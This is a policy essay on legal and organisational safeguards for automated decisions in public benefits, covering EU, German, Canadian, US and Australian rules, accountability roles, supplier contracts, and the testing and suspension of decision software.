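The test of meaningful involvement is whether officials had a real chance to change the outcome, not how often they corrected errors. The experiment in Los Angeles suggests that a caseworker can have authority, training and the whole file and still accept most wrong recommendations. The law would then treat the decision as human, and the extra protections for automated decisions would not apply. An office could reduce this risk by publishing how many planted errors its reviewers catch, but none of these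 laws sets a minimum rate for catching errors.

Another answer is to regulate systems that inform a decision as well as those that make it. Canada's Directive and the US memorandum both do this, so adding a human approval step doesn't remove the duties. Australian privacy law will do something similar on a smaller scale from 10 December 2026. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that privacy policies must then disclose the kinds of significant decisions that a program makes alone, and also those where it does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. An agency can't leave a recommendation tool out of its policy merely because an official signs off on the decision.

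A drawback of this approach is that if every tool used in a decision triggers the full set of duties, an office will spend its time assessing spreadsheets and search boxes, and staff may come to treat the assessments as paperwork. Canada's levels reduce the burden for tools that can do little harm. On balance, it seems better to base most duties on how much harm a wrong output can do and how much weight that output carries in the decision. The category of solely automated decisions can then have a narrower use, such as guaranteeing that a person will look at the case if the claimant asks.

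Where the law forbids automating judgement, a legislature that wants to automate a benefit may be tempted to replace officials' discretion with a formula. This satisfies Germany's general rule because officials have nothing left to judge, but it can leave them as powerless as the delegates in Australian aged care. A parliament should therefore ask what officials were using their discretion for before removing it.

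### What is in force, and what is only proposed

Several of these rules have recently changed or are about to. At the end of November 2026, they stood as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, not amended |
| AI Act, duties on oversight and logs for benefits systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| German and Finnish rules on automated decisions | In force |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | New rules in force since February 2026 |
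| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal departments |
| US, memorandum M-25-21 | In force, minimum practices due since April 2026 |
| Australia, separate authorisations in individual statutes | In force |
| Australia, disclosure in privacy policies | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
| Australia, private member's bill on automated decisions | Introduced on 7 September 2026 |
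| Australia, government framework | In preparation |

The two EU entries belong to the same legislative package, the Digital Omnibus, and are easy to confuse. The EU adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It postponed the duties for benefits systems and the other uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays to standards, guidance and national authorities. A benefits office that buys a system today is therefore not yet bound by Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already used into compliance, so the stop function may not be compulsory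 everywhere for years.

The part on data protection is still under negotiation. The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise among the member states that left the article unchanged. But a draft of 21 May 2026 from the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, returned to the article, with wording that restores the individual's "right not to be subject to" such decisions.

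The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once its members agree their own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until both sides agree, Article 22 applies as before. The dispute matters more to banks and insurers than to benefits offices, because the May draft keeps the separate exception for decisions that a law authorises.

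In Australia, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The framework would include a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language, and access for independent experts to the business rules. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework in November 2024. iTnews reports that the government has since made it one of five priorities for AI safety, with the Attorney-General in charge. The framework has not yet become law.

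On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she promises one standard for the whole federal government, with human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. According to a machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, agencies would also have to assess risks before they automate, notify people and explain decisions to them. According to the same summary, the bill would generally forbid agencies from automating discretionary judgements, create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them.

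Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted the royal commission's two recommendations and implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government has implemented neither, but "accepted" slightly overstates its commitment. Its consultation paper committed it only to "considering opportunities" for reform and to considering a monitoring body. Under that wording, it could still introduce a framework with few binding duties, or no framework.

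The bill's override rule would help people like Joan Hartley, the aged care applicant, more than its ban on automating discretion would. A fixed formula sets her funding level, so the government could argue that there is no discretion left to automate. The override rule would still apply, because it requires that an official be able to replace a high-risk result. But the bill has little chance of passing without the government's support, because Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives.

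A public register would be the easiest part for the government to adopt. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they were using automation, and none published its policy on using it, iTnews reports. The new privacy duty will improve on this, but a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions in general terms. The decision letter itself needs to tell someone in Brandt's position that software made the award, which figures it used, and which official can change the award.

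## Who is responsible, and how a system moves from advising to deciding

The official named in Ilse Brandt's letter can change her award but may have had nothing to do with the mistake. If the city's system is advisory, the decision record names only the caseworker who accepted the €200 recommendation. If it is autonomous, the records identify the people who set the income rule, approved the software's release or could have stopped it. But somebody also chose to use the tax office's total as the income figure in the advisory version, and that person is easy to overlook because a caseworker approved the result.

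### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something they barely controlled, while the technology's reputation stays intact.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks, but early press coverage focused on human error.

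The operators were partly to blame because they made the accident worse. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) asks whether a person could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. It would be unfair to blame a caseworker who has three minutes per claim and no payslip on the screen, since they have little information and little chance to act differently. A caseworker deserves some of the blame if they have 12 minutes and the payslip in view but accept €200 without reading the payslip.

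In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green gives the Austrian employment service as an example of an agency that shifts blame to its frontline officials. The service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public had doubts. It could therefore take credit for the algorithm and leave its counsellors to answer for mistakes. This is good evidence of how an agency can prepare to shift blame, but it doesn't show that any counsellor was punished.

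Officials who handle benefits may be less exposed to blame than nuclear operators. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. The public learned of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Benefit errors also usually come to light slowly. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, he faulted the two agencies and their policy, legal and quality work, and did not single out the officers who had recorded that job seekers had no excuse.

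The Post Office's Horizon scandal is an exception to the pattern. Subpostmasters took the blame for years without any public disaster, because each shortfall looked like one person's dishonesty and the Post Office, which accused them, controlled the evidence. They were not public officials, but a benefits office could similarly discipline a caseworker for one bad award without checking whether colleagues had accepted the same error. The moral crumple zone therefore seems to fit best those public officials whose decision precedes a sudden, public tragedy, such as a child's death, and those whose employer investigates them one at a time. Elish writes about public perceptions, so her idea does not predict who will pay compensation.

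### When nobody clicked

An autonomous system has no reviewer to blame for an individual decision, so people may blame the software. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), an algorithm can cause harm but can't be morally to blame, and treating it as the culprit lets the responsible person or institution avoid blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) cites research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. The paper suggests that explanations can strengthen this tendency, because software that seems to give reasons looks more like a responsible agent. Brandt's letter should therefore say "the city used the tax office's figure of €1,500" rather than "the system assessed your income".

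Responsibility can also be spread among so many people that nobody feels responsible. Elish mentions the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and managers are involved that it is hard to see what each of them did. Where the law treats a computer's decision as a named official's, as in Australia, a claimant knows whom to sue. But no department head can check every decision, so the department still has to divide the checking among officials who can do it.

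### Four jobs that need a name

Both types of system need the same four roles, with different duties:

| Role | Advisory system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | Gives reviewers enough time, information and authority, and answers for how many errors they miss | Approves the release and answers for the decisions the software makes |
| Official with authority to suspend | Withdraws the recommendations, so that caseworkers decide without them | Stops decisions and pending payments, and starts the fallback process |
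| Owner of the rules | Keeps the rules and the reviewers' screen consistent with the law | Does the same, and also sets limits and referral rules |
| Monitor outside the delivery team | Plants test claims and has a sample decided again | Has a sample decided again and compares the log with bank records |

Under the first version of Australia's policy on government AI, an agency could comply without making anyone answerable for a particular system. The policy required each agency to name an accountable official, but the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountable officials* explained that the policy did not make this person responsible for the agency's AI use cases. Version 2.0 of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* now also covers "accountable use case owners", and accountable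 officials must report new high-risk uses to the DTA.

The official who can suspend a system should not need a minister's approval, because a minister who has announced the system has a reason to keep it running. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* shows that the head of Australia's employment department could act alone. The department head still took almost 10 months to pause the cancellations.

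Brandt's city could let a duty manager suspend the software for up to five working days on reasonable suspicion. The manager would tell the director and the responsible politician the same day, and the director would then extend or lift the suspension in writing. Restarting the software should be harder than stopping it, and should require both the rule owner and the monitor to agree. Some suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary, which is acceptable if the fallback process continues to pay tenants. The city should not punish a manager who had good grounds for such a suspension.

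The monitor needs to be independent of those who want the system to succeed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines the chief AI officers of US agencies as "change agents and AI advocates". They must also reduce the risks of higher-impact AI, but they can waive the minimum safeguards. An official whose job is to promote AI may still judge its risks fairly, but people shouldn't have to rely on that.

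Large public programmes often organise these checks as "three lines of defence". Frontline procedures and software controls come first, then oversight by risk, legal and compliance staff, and then internal audit. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review of the job-seeker penalty system that DEWR commissioned, found these lines underdeveloped, inconsistently applied or absent in practice. For example, the software had no report that flagged external providers whose decisions fell outside the expected range. A small city might struggle to staff three lines, but it could swap monitoring staff with a neighbouring city.

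### When the statute changes

An amendment can make correct software unlawful overnight, as happened with the Australian penalties. A procedure called change control should prevent this. The rule owner finds every rule in the software that the amendment affects, has it changed and tested, and pauses any rule that still does not match the law when the amendment takes effect.

Staff need a list that links each rule in the program to its legal basis. DEWR's documents catalogued more than 370 business rules, but Deloitte found that the documents did not consistently connect the rules to legislation or policy. They also mixed rules about job seekers with rules that only kept the software running. Without links to the law, staff can't look up a section of the statute and find which parts of the program depend on it.

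Suppose Brandt's city has fixed its handling of back pay, and parliament then amends section 12(3) of the housing-benefit rules from 1 January. The section now also excludes holiday payouts from income, and tells the city to consider excluding other one-off payments that would cause hardship if counted. A search for "12(3)" would lead to the first three rows below:

| Rule in the software | Effect of the amendment | From 1 January |
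|---|---|---|
| Subtract back pay from income | The rule must subtract holiday payouts too | The new version runs, or caseworkers decide claims with a holiday payout |
| Refer claims if the incomes differ by more than €100 | None | The rule continues |
| Letter text on one-off payments | The text describes the old law | The city replaces it |
| No rule exists | Somebody must consider hardship | Caseworkers decide claims with other one-off payments |

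The search can't find the case in the last row, because it only finds rules that exist. Somebody also has to read the amended section from the beginning and match every step it requires to a rule or an official. The Australian change from "must" to "may" was of this kind, because it added a judgement the software had no rule for.

Before the release, staff should run old claims through the new version and check that only the expected awards change. Programmers call this regression testing. If 30 of 1,000 past claims include a holiday payout but 80 awards change, the city needs to explain the other 50. Deloitte reports lapses in DEWR's regression testing and many hasty fixes to the code. Someone who has read the statute but not the program should work out the expected awards, because a programmer who misunderstood the law will repeat the mistake in the tests.

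The work should start while the amendment is still a draft. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR consulted Services Australia, the payments agency, only in the month before it introduced a large bill. He recommended giving all staff a guide to each agency's role when drafting begins. Duggan, DEWR's current Secretary, reports that the agencies now have a joint protocol and are mapping the processes that can affect payments. Staff need both, because even if they know from the protocol whom to ask, they may not know what to ask about without the map.

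People also struggle with changing laws. The Attorney-General's Department cites a 2004 report that attributed errors in decisions to frequent amendments and the need to apply different provisions at different times. Once the city has corrected its software, every new claim gets the new rule that same day, while caseworkers may apply the old one for weeks. The city loses this advantage of automation if nobody notices the amendment.

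### What the supplier must allow

A city that buys its software can do all this only if the contract lets it. The contract should cover at least the following:

| Contract term | What could happen to Brandt without it |
|---|---|
| The city can export complete logs at any time, including after the contract ends | She appeals after the city has changed supplier, and nobody can open the record |
| The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version and keeps the old one available for comparison | An overnight update starts counting back pay as wages |
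| The city can suspend any function at once without a penalty | A manager keeps faulty software running because the city must pay for a minimum number of decisions |
| Auditors, ombudsmen and courts can inspect the rules, in confidence where necessary | The appeals officer learns that the calculation is a trade secret |

US government policy is a useful basis for the third term. OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using non-compliant systems and to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs inadequately. These duties fall on the agency, so an agency that signs a contract without a right to suspend may have to choose between breaking the policy and paying for a system it can't use. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump memoranda set minimum risk practices that agencies must have in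 place before using AI. Suppliers therefore have little reason to treat such conditions as one administration's passing preference.

Suppliers will charge for these rights. A fair compromise might be for the city to keep paying a basic fee if its own data caused the suspension, and to pay nothing if the supplier's update did.

Trade secret protection should depend on what the supplier wants to hide. A supplier has little claim to secrecy for a rule that applies a housing-benefit statute, because the statute is public and tenants need to know how the city reads it. It has a better claim for the code of a general language model. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right to an explanation.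 A contract can set up the same arrangement for systems the ruling does not cover.

### Auditors from outside

In an audit of the Australian penalty system, Deloitte found that its three software faults, including the one caused by a repair, had affected at least 1,326 people. Two of the faults had gone undetected for more than five years. Deloitte received no records of the human decisions that the law required in discretionary cases. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had treated one person.

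The figure of 1,326 covers only faults that DEWR had already found, and many of the staff Deloitte interviewed doubted that they knew of them all. DEWR commissioned the review from Deloitte rather than an independent audit office, and the review did not follow auditing standards. Deloitte reissued it in September 2025 to correct errors in its citations and its summary of a court case, but maintains that the changes did not affect its findings. The main criticisms are more credible because the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately reached many of the same conclusions and treats the review as confirming them.

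An ombudsman or audit office can publish conclusions that the agency would rather not disclose. But DEWR did not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations until almost five months after it had paused them, and he has asked agencies to report such errors quickly. The city should therefore have to notify an outside body whenever it suspends a system. An audit should also report numbers that others can compare, such as the error rate in a random sample and the number of days between the first warning and the halt.

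Public registers can help outsiders decide where to look. US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with their risk determinations and any waivers from the minimum practices, each with a justification, according to the National Law Review. Australia's policy requires an internal register, according to ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers. An internal register helps an agency keep track of its own systems but doesn't help outsiders such as Brandt's lawyer.

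DEWR plans to go further for employment services. Its *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* describes draft safeguards, including a monitoring register that the department would publish and update every year. Consultation closed on 28 September 2026, and DEWR wants the framework to start in 2027, five years after Parliament required it. Annual updates are too slow for some changes. If Brandt's city lets its software start deciding claims in February, the register should list the change that day, along with the latest error rate and the official who can suspend the software.

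### A trial that affects nobody

The city should run a shadow trial before it lets advisory software decide claims. The software computes and records an award for every claim, but caseworkers decide the claims as before, without seeing its answers. When the software and a caseworker disagree, either could be wrong, so experienced staff decide the claim again without knowing which answer came from the software. They also check a sample of claims where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

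An average can hide a group for which the software works badly. The results of a trial with 10,000 claims might be:

| Tenants | Claims | Wrong awards | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With regular wages | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| With irregular pay | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

The software would meet a 2% target overall, yet one tenant in five with irregular pay would get the wrong amount. The city should let the software decide only claims from tenants with regular wages, provided it can identify them reliably. The city should also compare error rates by characteristics such as age, disability and nationality, where the law lets it use the data. It should be cautious about results for small groups, because if the trial includes only 60 tenants with a foreign employer and finds no errors among them, the true error rate for such tenants could still be almost 5%.

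Next, the city checks whether mistakes in each function can be reversed. It estimates how long a mistake would go unnoticed and whether the city could then put the person back in the position they would otherwise have been in. Refusals and cuts fail this check if a tenant could lose their flat before an appeal succeeds, so the software's role in them should remain advisory even if it computes them as accurately as awards.

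A shadow trial doesn't test payments, letters or the halt procedure, because none of the system's decisions take effect. The city should rehearse a halt before launch and then begin with small batches.

The accountable official should authorise the change from advising to deciding in a signed document that lists the legal provision, the software version, the functions and groups it covers, and the trial results. The authorisation should expire after a year, so that somebody has to review the evidence and sign again instead of letting the software keep deciding until somebody objects.

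The same document should state when the software goes back to advising. The city might require this when the error rate in any group exceeds 2%, when the rule owner has not checked an amendment, or when the supplier makes an update without announcing it. If the city sets these conditions only after a problem appears, managers who depend on the software will be tempted to argue that the problem is tolerable.

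Moving a system back from deciding to advising requires staff. The Australian government announced A$44 million to repair the penalty system, and The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that most of it will go towards human decision-makers. Those staff also need to stay in practice, so the city could have caseworkers decide one claim in ten from scratch. At 500 claims a day and 30 minutes each, this would take a little over three caseworkers, and the monitor could compare their decisions with the software's.

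### The change that nobody authorises

An advisory system can also become autonomous in practice without a trial or a signature. Each year, the office gets more claims and doesn't replace the caseworkers who leave. The process still requires a click, and the organisation chart stays the same. In Brandt's city, the figures might look like this:

| Indicator | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
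| Caseworkers | 10 | 6 |
| Claims per day | 300 | 500 |
| Minutes available per claim | 15 | 5.4 |
| Claims where the caseworker opened a document | 90% | 35% |
| Suggested awards accepted | 91% | 98% |
| Planted errors caught | 70% | 25% |

The rise in acceptance is ambiguous, as any agreement rate is. Reviewers also caught fewer planted errors, which shows that the review got worse, provided the test claims were equally difficult in both years. The share of claims for which reviewers opened a document suggests why. Other warning signs are a higher referral threshold, bursts of approvals at the end of a shift, and more reversals per 1,000 decisions on appeal.

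The monitor should report these figures every quarter to the official who sets staffing levels. If reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors, for example, that official should have a month to hire caseworkers, send fewer claims through the software, or apply for authorisation to run it as an autonomous system. If the official does nothing and a hurried caseworker then accepts the €200 figure in Brandt's case, the quarterly report is evidence that the official knew the review had stopped working.
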